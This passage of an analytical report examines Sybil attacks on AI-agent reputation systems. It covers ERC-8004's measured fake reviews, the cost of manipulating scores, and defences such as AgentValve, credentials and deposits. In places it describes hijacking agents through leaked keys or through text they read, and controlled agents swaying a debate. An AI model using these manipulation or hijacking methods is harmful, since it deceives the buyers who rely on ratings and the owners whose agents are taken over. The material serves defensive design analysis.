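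Many of the supposed agents may not have been agents, since a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

Moltbook was made for entertainment and offered little to gain from cheating, so the ratio is evidence of how easy agents' names are to create, not of how many people abuse them. Abuse has appeared where a good reputation is worth money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that reviews researchers flagged as Sybil activity affected 81% of the valid ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum that offered a service.

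Giving new agents very little influence doesn't prevent Sybil attacks if an attacker can create them for free. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a plan for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, combines EigenTrust with a minimum weight for new agents. An attacker's influence then grows at most in proportion to the number of its identities. If a new agent had a hundredth of an established agent's vote, 10,000 new agents would still have as much influence as 100 established ones. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that creating another agent costs almost nothing, and that reputation scores therefore need support from other measures, such as limits on how quickly agents can register.

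EigenTrust was designed for file-sharing networks, where a peer's past uploads gave some indication of what its next one would be like. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that such systems don't handle cases where somebody has replaced an agent's code. The Agent Name Service doesn't handle these cases either.

Attackers can take over other people's agents instead of creating new names, a variant of the Sybil attack that Reid and colleagues also describe. They cite an experiment in which a minority of controlled agents in a debate pulled the others towards the attacker's chosen answer by arguing confidently. On Moltbook, an attacker could have taken over every agent, because the site's database was open to anyone on the internet and contained the access keys of all 1.5 million. A rule of one agent per person would not have prevented this, because the hijacked agents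 would have had real, separate owners.

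## ERC-8004: an open reputation registry measured

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It does little to stop one party from rating an agent under many names. Anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate it, usually for a few cents or less. Because all the records are public, researchers have checked how much of the feedback is likely to come from real customers.

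### Three registries and one rule

The ERC-8004 standard defines three registries. Each is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that applies the same published rules to everyone.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a non-fungible token (NFT). Whoever holds the token owns the identity and can appoint operators to manage it. The token points to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where it accepts work. The owner writes this file, just as an agent's operator writes its A2A card. According to a draft on Ethereum's standards site, the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

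The reputation registry holds feedback from clients. A client submits a number and up to two tags that name what the number measures, such as uptime or response time. The client can also link to a file with details, and anyone can attach a reply. Clients can mark their own feedback as withdrawn, but nobody can delete a rating or expel a dishonest reviewer.

The contract bars only an agent's owner and operators from rating it. It identifies them by wallet address, and a wallet is little more than a pair of keys, so an owner can create a new one, send it a small sum, and rate the agent from there.

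The validation registry is for stronger evidence. An agent's owner or operator asks a validator to check a piece of work, and only that validator can post the result. The validator might repeat the work, with a deposit at stake, or check a signature from protected hardware. Because the owner chooses the validator, a relying party still has to know which validators to trust.

Earlier drafts were stricter about feedback. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required clients as well as agents to register, and clients could rate an agent only if it had authorised them when it accepted the task. A later draft let unregistered clients give feedback but kept the authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version now in use has dropped the authorisation and the score limits. Ratings can now be negative and have decimals, a change that *ERC-8004 Trustless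 Agents Reference Implementation* dates to the January 2026 revision.

One contributor to *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, had argued for removing the authorisation because it "does not solve the Sybil/spam problem" and only discouraged feedback. The contributor was right about self-praise, since a dishonest owner would authorise their own fake clients. But the authorisation also protected honest agents from bad ratings by strangers who had never used them, though it let dishonest agents avoid bad ratings from real customers too. Now that it is gone, a competitor can post a false rating directly.

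### Many registrations, few working agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and five colleagues, covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The three blockchains together had 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
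| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

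Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, had both a valid registration file and a declared service. The number of working agents is probably lower, because a file can list an address that doesn't respond. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BSC, most had a valid file, but few of those files declared a service. The same description, of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", appeared for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC.

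Ownership was also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents, and nearly half of all agents came from 446 bulk transactions. Some of this has an innocent explanation. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base, then transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Owners can also reasonably reserve an identity before an agent is ready. But most owners who added a file later did so within a day, so identities still empty after a few weeks will probably stay empty.

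The registry has kept growing. The updated survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations by 1 September 2026. That is three times the May total, but it covers 16 blockchains instead of three. The survey concluded that adoption was large but that the money changing hands was still limited.

Most agents also have no reputation to consult. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on an Ethereum research forum, examined Ethereum's records up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had never received client feedback. Only 35 had feedback from more than four clients. Most reviewers were ordinary accounts, not registered agents. One reply pointed out that agents may deal with one another without recording it on the blockchain, so the registry could miss much real activity. That is a fair objection to using these figures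 to measure trade between agents, but a relying party still can't use the registry to judge an agent that has no feedback.

### Four conditions for a useful score

ERC-8004 has no official score. Its contract averages whichever ratings the relying party selects by reviewer and tag. Xiong and colleagues examined the simplest choice, the average of all an agent's ratings, and found that it met none of the four conditions they set for it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average to any value they choose. Each rating must come from a real interaction with the agent, and manipulating the score must cost more than it brings in.

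Reviewers use the rating number for very different things. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures. Another 2,946 ratings had the tag "trade", and all of them were zero. Comparing only ratings with the same tag doesn't always solve this, because some people who used the tag "review" on Ethereum apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent that got 4 out of 5 from one customer and 100 out of 100 from another would average 52.

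The average is also easy to move because the contract accepts numbers up to 10³⁸. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the average to *t* with one more rating, *x*. The total afterwards must be (*n* + 1)*t*, so the attacker needs

*x* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

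A maximum rating, *v*, would prevent this, but an attacker could still submit several ratings at the maximum. After *k* of them, the total is *nm* + *kv* and the number of ratings is *n* + *k*. For the average to reach *t*, *nm* + *kv* must be at least (*n* + *k*)*t*. The smallest number that achieves this is

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v* − *t*), rounded up.

For example, an agent with 10 ratings that average 80 needs 10 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. At the median fee on Base, these cost 2.7 cents in total. Raising the average to 95 instead would take 30 ratings of 100 and cost about 8 cents. If the agent started with 1,000 ratings, reaching 90 would take 1,000 more and cost $2.70.

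Few agents have close to 1,000 ratings. Among ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90. An attacker needs only one wallet, because the contract lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

### Ratings without evidence

A reviewer can attach proof of payment or a reference to the task, but the contract doesn't require or check either, and almost nobody attaches them. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page in the company's registry browser, shows that an agent on Base received a score of 100 for "privacy" on 5 February, with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." QuickNode also shows that a different agent on Ethereum received the same score and comment the next day. Neither record includes any description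 of work by the agent.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers had made but not mentioned. Agents often pay for services through x402, a protocol that settles small charges in digital dollars. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made a payment of the kind x402 uses, and they had written 5.1% of the ratings. The researchers call this test generous because it counted payments to anyone, not just to agents the reviewer had rated. But it would miss customers who had paid in another currency, paid from a different wallet or used a free service. So some of the other 94% of reviewers may be real customers, but a relying party has no payment record to support their ratings.

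Manipulation cost very little compared with the payments agents received. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could clearly attribute, the median total was $0.70, which is 259 times the fee for one rating. This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, since an attacker would not gain the agent's whole income and few people would cheat for 70 cents. The bigger problem is that the fee doesn't rise with the amount at stake. An agent seeking a $50,000 supplier contract can raise its score as cheaply as one that sells weather reports.

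### Who was flagged, and how many could be genuine

A new wallet is empty, so somebody has to send it the blockchain's currency before it can pay the fee for a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced these first funds, sometimes back through several wallets, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. They also linked wallets across the three blockchains. They excluded smart contracts as sources but describe no similar exclusion for cryptocurrency exchanges.

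Treating wallets with the same first funder as one party could produce many false positives. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange account share a first funder. So do employees whose company funds their wallets and customers of a platform that funds theirs. A monitoring service that posts uptime figures from several wallets really is one party, but it may not be trying to deceive anyone.

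The researchers give no error rate, and nobody has a list of known genuine reviewers to check the method against. Comparing how much flagged and unflagged reviewers wrote gives some indication of its accuracy, but the results differ a good deal between blockchains.

On BSC, the flagging looks mostly right. The 45 or so flagged reviewers wrote about 630 ratings each, against about 35 for other reviewers. Twenty of them had the same funder and wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on BSC. They posted 6,295 of these within 24 hours, which is not how customers who merely used the same exchange would behave.

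The Ethereum figure is much more doubtful. The approximately 454 reviewers flagged there wrote fewer than three ratings each on average, while unflagged reviewers wrote about eleven. A cheat could have used many wallets a few times each, but ordinary customers would leave a similar pattern. All 40 Ethereum ratings with evidence of a payment or task came from flagged reviewers. Flagged ratings also reached a far larger share of the valid Ethereum agents that offered a service than of any other group. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers concentrated on the agents most likely to win business, but those agents would also have the most real customers.

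Data from Base support both readings. About 11,800 of its rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client could not have learned from the registry where to send them work. Software probably wrote most of the ratings these agents received. One operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the wallets made no transactions afterwards. The funding rule ignores contracts and would miss this group on its own, so the method can also produce false negatives.

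Flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 Base ratings that cited a payment. The researchers matched 669 of the 770 to real payments, so at least 612 of the ratings from flagged reviewers cited a real payment. These reviewers may have been paying themselves or citing other people's payments. However, 668 of the 669 payments went through the same platform, and if that platform also funded its users' wallets, many of the reviewers could be genuine.

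The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore better read as the share who may not be independent than as the share who cheated. Flagged ratings also did not always raise scores. Among agents that also had unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9 on BSC, and made almost no difference on Base.

Whether the flagged wallets belong to separate people matters less to a relying party than to the reviewers. A relying party can't establish this from the wallets alone, as Douceur showed. On BSC and Base, most rated agents have no feedback from outside the flagged groups, so even a relying party that suspects many false positives has little other evidence to use.

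### The designers' reply

The standard's designers never recommended averaging all the feedback, and the earlier draft on Ethereum's site warned that doing so would be open to Sybil attacks. The draft described the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and added, "We expect many players to build reputation systems". The contract now in use calculates an average only if the relying party supplies a list of reviewers to include.

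Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team before publication. They accept that the openness is deliberate, but argue that the services meant to judge reviewers don't exist yet and would have to start from the same unverified ratings. Filtering by tag doesn't solve the problem either, as long as people use the same tag with different rating scales. The Helixa project already ignores the contract's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base, but this helps only its users.

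The web is a reasonable precedent for this design, since links are raw public data and search engines do the ranking. But Google began with links that mostly predated link spam. ERC-8004 ratings have served only as reputation from the start, so scoring services have no honest early period from which to learn what normal feedback looks like. A relying party also needs a list of trusted reviewers, like TrustRank's seed set, and the standard doesn't specify where to get one.

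The openness does have one clear benefit. Xiong and colleagues could examine every rating without anyone's permission, which no outsider could do with Google's ranking signals. They made six recommendations for the next version:

1. Define a single test of whether an agent is live, and leave inactive identities out of search results.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range, specify whether higher or lower is better, and reserve one tag for overall ratings.
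3. Replace the average with a measure that extreme values can't distort, such as the median, and limit each reviewer's influence.
4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least record which ratings do.
5. Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose.
6. Group reviewers by common funding or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

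The first two would make the registry easier to use even if nobody cheated. Some developers already restrict ratings to a range of 0 to 100 in their own versions. The median would protect agents from a single absurd rating, but an attacker could still raise the median of the agent with 10 ratings to 100 by submitting 11 perfect scores, at a cost of about 3 cents on Base. If the registry also limited each reviewer's influence, the attacker would need only 11 wallets.

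Proof of payment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an operator that pays its own agent gets a genuine receipt and most of the money back. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), an internet-draft, cites measurements over 280 days in which 21% of agent payments were classed as fictitious and another 64% as payments within a group of linked accounts.

If a registry grouped reviewers by funder, it would repeat the false positives of the study's method. Honest reviewers who funded their wallets through the same exchange would have to share one group's influence. Attackers who knew the rule could avoid it by funding their wallets from different sources, so it would then mainly limit honest reviewers.

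### Reputations for sale

An agent's identity is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it. When the token is transferred, the contract clears the agent's payment address so that money doesn't keep going to the seller, but all the ratings stay. The buyer can then point the token to a new registration file and run different software under the old reputation.

The Agent Name Service has a rule against inheriting a seller's reputation, whereas ERC-8004 treats transferability as a feature because it lets existing marketplaces display and trade agents. In the *ERC-8004* thread, someone who had written another token standard imagined buying a trading agent with a perfect score and a 200% profit, then losing money because the market had changed. They objected that a score earned in one setting does little to predict performance in another, even if the buyer doesn't change the software.

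Transfers are at least public, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) links them to each agent's registration and feedback. A relying party could therefore disregard ratings from before the last transfer, but this would also exclude some honest ratings, because platforms such as Nookplot routinely transfer identities to their users. If the owner sells the wallet's private key instead of the token, the blockchain shows no transfer.

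An owner with a bad record can register a new identity more easily than find a buyer for the old one. New identities are cheap, and the registries on different blockchains don't share ratings. An owner can declare that two identities belong to the same agent, but nobody verifies this, and only 629 of the 173,473 agents declared registrations on more than one main network. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between agents' scores on different blockchains in the cases they could compare.

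*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on the Ethereum research forum, would link these identities, and an agent would keep its penalties even if its owner removed a link. Xiong and colleagues think the ratings on each blockchain should be made more reliable first. Otherwise an attacker could build a reputation on the cheapest blockchain and use it on all the others, much as one careless certificate authority could endanger every website.

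### A validation registry still to come

The validation registry could provide better evidence than ratings, but no working version appears to exist on the main networks. In late April 2026, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks while a working group decided how to handle evidence from protected hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks by mid-May. In June, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced that its network had joined the standard, but listed only the identity and reputation contracts. According to the documentation for *erc 8004 contracts*, the standard's code, the validation part is still under discussion and will be revised "later this year". In October, *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard.

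Some companies have built their own systems in the meantime. Nillion (2026) launched a validation service for ERC-8004 agents in February, but on its own network. Later in the *ERC-8004* thread, a developer described a system in which anyone can dispute an agent's calculation within 24 hours, and whoever is wrong loses a deposit. The system's connection to the validation registry was running only on a test network.

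Even with a working registry, relying parties would still have to decide whose validation to accept. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, points out that a single validator may take a bribe or collude with the agent, making its approval worthless. The draft would let a client require several validators from a minimum number of separate operators. However, whoever collects their answers could leave out an unfavourable one, and in the first version a client could not detect this from the published results. The minimum also protects the client only if the operators really are separate, which is what the reputation registry can't establish about its reviewers.

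## Designs that make gaming expensive

A false rating on ERC-8004 costs at most a few cents, however much is at stake. Several designs try to make cheating harder when there is more to gain. They limit each agent to the trust others have extended to it, check who is behind it, require payments or deposits, or replace ratings with evidence. None can prove that two strangers are separate people, but they can make it much harder for one person to pose as two.

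### A shared limit for everyone behind the attacker

AgentValve is a blockchain payment protocol for agents. It records how much each agent trusts others as amounts of money. A buyer can pay a provider only if one or more chains of trust lead from the buyer to the provider, with enough unused trust to cover the payment.

Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to an attacker, and nobody else extends any. The attacker creates a thousand fake agents and declares 1,000 units of trust in each. Any payment from an honest buyer to a fake agent must cross one of the two links from honest agents to the attacker, so the thousand fakes share a limit of 20 units. If the limit applied to each fake separately, as in the maximum-flow scores, buyers could lose up to 20,000.

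The limit is shared because each payment reserves trust. When a buyer pays, the provider receives the money at once, and the contract sets aside the same amount on every link in the chain so that no other payment can use it. The buyer's rating then decides what happens to the reserved trust:

- A good rating releases it and adds a new direct link, worth the amount of the payment, from the buyer to the provider.
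- A neutral rating, or silence until a deadline, releases it and adds nothing.
- A bad rating destroys it on every link in the chain. An agent that trusted a cheat therefore loses some of the trust that others had placed in it.

An attacker can raise the limit by doing honest work. If the limit starts at $20 and honest buyers spend $20 and are satisfied, it rises to $40. To steal $50,000 at once, the attacker must first complete $49,980 of business that honest buyers rate well. This is a real obstacle, but customers pay the attacker for that work, and a software service may cost little to provide.

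*AgentValve* tested the protocol with up to 10,000 fake identities, on a network derived from Ethereum transactions and on artificial ones. The amount at risk did not change under AgentValve, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simpler rules, which counted good ratings or added up reported sales. AgentValve's result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. The simplest payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21 and used about three times as much computation as an ordinary token transfer. A chain of eight links used more than eight times as much. However, 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data went to someone the sender had paid before, so most payments might need only one link.

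AgentValve also blocks honest business, which is a more serious drawback. The Ethereum network had 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, and the median link was worth about $12. Of 100 sampled payments, 44 exceeded the trust available by any route, and even the most generous search settings allowed only 50. Nearly all payments went through in an artificial network of 8,192 agents when the search could combine several chains, but those agents had six links each, compared with an average of about one and a half for the real participants. The real market would have to become much denser for the protocol to be practical.

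The limit also applies only to losses at any one moment. A buyer who receives bad legal advice may not find out for months, long after the rating deadline. By then the protocol has released the trust, and the attacker can use it again.

A malicious buyer can also damage trust between honest agents. Suppose a chain can have at most six links. The attacker pays an honest provider $10 and gives a good rating, which creates a $10 link. It then pays an accomplice $10 through that link and four links between honest agents, and gives a bad rating. This destroys $40 of trust between honest agents, and the accomplice keeps the second $10. If the honest provider refunds the first $10, the link remains, so the attack costs little more than transaction fees. On the Ethereum network, the average damage in tests peaked at 3.6 times the attacker's payments. An attacker can also stop honest buyers from using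 trust by repeatedly reserving it and letting each deadline pass.

### Endorsements without amounts

A web of trust also starts from a trusted party, but it usually has no amounts. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes one for agents with names in the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), such as alice.eth. The owner of a name can endorse another name with marginal or full trust. The organiser of a joint task chooses a gatekeeper, and an agent may take part if a chain of endorsements leads from the gatekeeper to that agent.

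A thousand fake names that endorse only one another have no such chain. But if the gatekeeper endorses the attacker, the attacker can endorse all thousand, and each will pass. Endorsements have no numerical weight, so the thousandth counts as much as the first. Organisers can reduce the risk by limiting chains to two steps, accepting only full trust, or requiring every chain to pass through an established member. With a two-step limit, an attacker endorsed only by an ordinary member can get in but can't bring in anyone else.

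A gatekeeper can also deny a name, which overrides other members' endorsements of it. The denial doesn't cover a second name that leads to the same agent. Whoever buys a name inherits its endorsements, much as the buyer of an ERC-8004 identity inherits its ratings. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire within 90 days, which limits how long a buyer can use them but doesn't stop the buyer from inheriting them.

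### One credential per person

A registry could instead check who runs each agent. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and linking all their agents to it. A Moltbook user with ninety agents, for example, would have only one vote.

Counting principals instead of agents also keeps copies of an agent from gaining extra votes. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that hundreds of copies can present the same valid credential and inflate a vote. The credential also can't show that an agent is still following its principal's instructions, because an attacker may have hijacked the agent through text it read.

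The main weakness is that people can rent out their identities. In the ERC-8004 example, eleven false reviewers cost about 3 cents and are enough to raise the median score of the agent with ten ratings. If renting a verified identity cost $20 (an invented price), eleven would cost $220. That would deter someone who sells weather reports, but not someone who hopes to steal $50,000. A review seller could also reuse the same eleven identities for a hundred customers, reducing the cost to $2.20 per customer. To detect this, a registry would have to look for groups of principals who keep endorsing the same agents.

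Companies create another gap because, if each one counts as a principal, one person can register ten and get ten votes. The registry could trace every company to the people who control it, but a fraudster can pay others to act as directors, and a large public company may have no single controlling owner. A rule designed for individuals therefore needs a separate way to count companies.

Some honest people would have no credential. Reid and colleagues compare the check to existing ones that use state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which they say are hard to scale. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. If these people ask a relative or employer to register their agents, the registry can't distinguish that arrangement from a rented identity.

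A public list of everyone's agents would also reveal a lot about people's lives. China has built a national system that hides agents' principals from businesses. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) helped to build the system and describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. Its launch was due in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity, partly with a facial check, and gives the State Information Center a code instead of a name. The center links the code to the person's agents. To trace an agent to a person, a legal authority has to get the code from the center and then the name from the ministry.

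Neither agency alone can identify the principal, but both belong to the same state. Only law and procedure, not cryptography, prevent an improper search, and nobody notifies the person identified. He et al. acknowledge that the design protects people from businesses but not from a state that compels both agencies. They also expect a market in verified accounts, like those that other real-name systems have produced. A trace would then lead to whoever rented out the account, and that person could register any number of agents because the system checks each person only once.

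This kind of privacy also weakens reputation. Businesses can't see that two agents have the same principal, so they can't ban a principal or tell whether ten reviewers are one person. The State Information Center can cut off all of a principal's agents, but its procedures allow this only when authorised government agencies ask.

A registry could get most of the benefit by giving each person one permanent code that is different from their code in any other registry. It could then count principals without learning their names, and registries couldn't combine their records by comparing codes. Some people would still be recognisable from what their agents do, such as booking appointments for one household.

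### Payments and deposits

If a registry accepts ratings only with proof of payment, false complaints become expensive. A competitor has to buy something from the agent it wants to harm, and the victim keeps the money. False praise remains much cheaper, because an operator who pays its own agent gets back everything except the fees.

Suppose that each payment is *P*, the payment service keeps a share *f*, and posting a rating costs *g*. Then *k* false ratings cost

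*k*(*fP* + *g*).

Paying oneself is unprofitable only if the fees and the cost of the ratings exceed the gain from the better reputation. With $1 payments, a 3% fee and a median cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base, ten false ratings cost about 33 cents. Each payment would have to be about $167,000 to deter an operator who expects to steal $50,000 with those ten ratings.

A minimum payment that high would exclude almost every honest customer. Limiting the size of the next order is more practical. If an agent has verified sales of *V*, faking them all would have cost at least *fV* in fees. If a buyer never risks more than *fV*, one theft can't earn back those fees. With a 3% fee, a $50,000 order would require about $1.67 million in verified sales.

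This protection fails if the operator can use the same sales to cheat several buyers at once, so the buyers need a shared limit like AgentValve's. It also fails if the fee returns to the operator, for example through a rebate. A payment service that keeps the fees also has a reason to tolerate fake sales. Destroying the fees, as *AgentValve* suggests for those that new providers pay, keeps them from returning to the operator and removes the payment service's reason to tolerate fake sales.

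Real customers' ratings can also mislead. Reid and colleagues warn that language models tend to give praise too much weight when combining reports about agents. The researchers therefore want reputation systems to reward critical reports, which is harder if every critic first has to pay.

A deposit puts the seller's own money at risk. Suppose that a seller can gain *G* by cheating, and that a cheated buyer wins a dispute with probability *q*. If the seller then loses a deposit *D*, cheating is unprofitable on average when

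*qD* > *G*.

If a seller would gain $50,000 by cheating and a dispute has an 80% chance of succeeding, the deposit has to exceed $62,500 to deter it. Each deposit can back only one order at a time, because a single deposit would not deter a seller who could cheat ten such buyers at once. An honest seller gets the deposit back, but if it could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, tying up $62,500 for 30 days costs it about $257, or half a percent of the order.

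Somebody has to judge the disputes, and a missing delivery is easier to judge than a disappointing translation. Buyers could also threaten false disputes to get a discount. A deposit from the buyer would discourage this, but would also discourage honest buyers who aren't sure they can prove their case.

### Evidence instead of reputation

For some tasks, the buyer can test the result, for example by running a program the agent wrote. When that isn't possible, the agent may be able to prove how it produced the result. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods.

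In one design, the agent publishes its result and anyone can challenge it within a fixed period by repeating the calculation. Researchers have done this for a language model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary PCs. But the buyer has to wait until the period ends, and at least one honest party has to check the result. That party also needs the input, which makes the method awkward for confidential work.

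Attested hardware, in which the chip signs a fingerprint of the program it runs, is faster, but attacks have succeeded against Intel's version, SGX. Xia and colleagues consider attested hardware's guarantee the weakest of the three and worry that industry is adopting it by default because it is ready to use.

A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output requires no trust in a manufacturer or a challenger, but it is slow to produce. One system takes just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Another takes 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) with an 8-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. Xia and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods yet gives strong enough guarantees for high-stakes autonomous work by large language models.

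Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only which program ran on which input, so a model that gives bad financial advice can still produce a valid proof that it gave that advice.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is also working on proofs of claims about the companies behind agents. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) introduced the project, which has £2.4 million from ARIA, a British research funding agency. In the centre's main example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a new supplier. One candidate's agent claims that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential.

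A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Suppose the supplier's bank signs a record of the supplier's balance. The supplier can then prove that it has a validly signed record, dated this week, showing a balance of more than $1 million. The manufacturer's agent checks the proof with the bank's public key and learns nothing else about the balance. CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs could let agents reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, would not.

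Kleppmann objects that cryptography can prove only how one number relates to another. In the bank example, the bank's signature connects the number to real money. If the bank made a mistake or lied, the proof is still valid but the claim is false. An emissions sensor can also sign every reading correctly while attached to the wrong chimney. The buyer therefore has to trust whoever signed the data instead of trusting the supplier, which is an improvement only if the signer is more reliable.

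The supplier also chooses which records to use. A proof of a large bank balance doesn't rule out a larger debt elsewhere, or a loan that the supplier has to repay tomorrow. To prove that it has no other debts, the supplier would need a complete and trustworthy register of debts.

The supplier also can't prove that it will deliver next month, that its design is elegant, or that its agent is recommending what is best for the customer, because no record settles those claims. Proofs work best for facts that somebody reliable already records, such as a safety certificate or last year's output. To judge punctuality and care, a buyer still has to rely on past behaviour.

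### What honest newcomers would have to pay

In AgentValve, a new provider gets its first trust from a seed set of members presumed honest. The newcomer pays a nonrefundable fee and receives the same amount of trust, as long as the seed member has enough left in its budget. An attacker who pays $20 and immediately steals $20 gains nothing. But an honest newcomer also loses the $20, and can't take a larger order until customers have rated its work well or someone else has extended trust to it. Even if it always uses its full limit and every customer is satisfied, it needs five rounds of work before it can accept a $500 order. Under ERC-8107, a newcomer pays no fee but needs an introduction from somebody close enough to the gatekeeper, which favours people who already know such members.

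A personal credential is probably the easiest requirement to meet for people who have identity documents. They go through the check once, and even without a track record they can give a buyer someone to hold responsible. It may be the hardest requirement for people who lack documents or have good reason to hide from their government.

Rules that require proof of payment can cost an honest newcomer more than a cheat. The newcomer may have to work for ten customers at a loss to get its first ten ratings, while a cheat pays itself and loses 33 cents. If buyers also limit orders according to past fees, the newcomer may need years before it can compete for a large contract. A deposit would let it compete at once, but only if it has $62,500 to set aside. A bank could guarantee the deposit instead, but the bank would have to decide whether to trust a company with no record.

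Evidence is more promising for newcomers because it doesn't depend on past customers. But a company in its first month has no audited accounts, and a small workshop may not own machines that sign their production data. Setting up such records costs about the same for a small order as for a large one, so small suppliers would pay proportionally more.

Buyers can help newcomers by reserving some small orders for them, as EigenTrust did, but this works only if a personal credential or an entry fee keeps one attacker from taking most of those orders.

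## Who would run the registries, and who could check them

Somebody has to check the credentials, collect the fees and hold the deposits that keep fake agents out of a registry. Whoever does this can also refuse honest agents, overcharge them, or let in dishonest ones that pay. Domain companies, payment networks, standards bodies, governments and blockchain developers all have plans for part of the job, and each would gain from somewhat different rules.

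### The domain industry

GoDaddy was running the Agent Name Service (ANS) months before the Linux Foundation announced in June 2026 that it intended to host the project. *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*, published by It's FOSS, reports that GoDaddy's engineers built ANS on the company's existing DNS systems and on a certificate service with more than 100 million active certificates. The project's technical steering committee now governs the specification. CircleID lists Cisco, Cloudflare, Infoblox, Salesforce and the certificate authority DigiCert among the project's eleven backers.

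Whoever controls the specification doesn't automatically control the companies that register agents. In April, Courtney and colleagues left name allocation, fees, disputes and care of the root certificates to a later paper on governance. The November specification covers naming, registration, DNS records, logs, monitoring and authentication, according to the Linux Foundation. Operators apparently still have no common rules on how to contest a refusal or what registration will cost.

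A neutral host doesn't guarantee a balanced committee either. AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, runs an agent directory that can verify ANS identities. It lists seven people on its steering committee, including three from Cisco, which would need only one more vote for a majority.

GoDaddy sells domain names and certificates, so lenient admission would bring it more customers, but it could also profit from strictness. The Trust Index, the scoring system designed for ANS, gives a higher identity score to agents whose certificates name a verified organisation, and certificate authorities charge more for those certificates. The rule has a good security reason, since a payment agent needs to know which company it is paying. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of a high weight on identity reflects security and how much reflects GoDaddy's interest in sales.

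Identity Digital, a registry company that says it runs more than 34 million domains, supports a narrower proposal called DNSid. The division that developed DNSid became a separate company, Known, in September 2026. Identity Digital remains an investor in Known, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*. Known's advisers include the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission.

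Suppose Acme has an invoicing agent at invoices.acme.example. Under DNSid, Acme publishes a signed text record in DNS for that name. The record points to the agent's public keys, a log of its history and its current status. A customer's software can look up the record, check Acme's signature and see whether the agent is still active. If Acme later changes the keys or retires the agent, the log should still show who was responsible for the agent at the time of a disputed invoice. The internet-draft *DNSid* (2026) describes the log only in abstract terms, so somebody still has to decide who would keep it.

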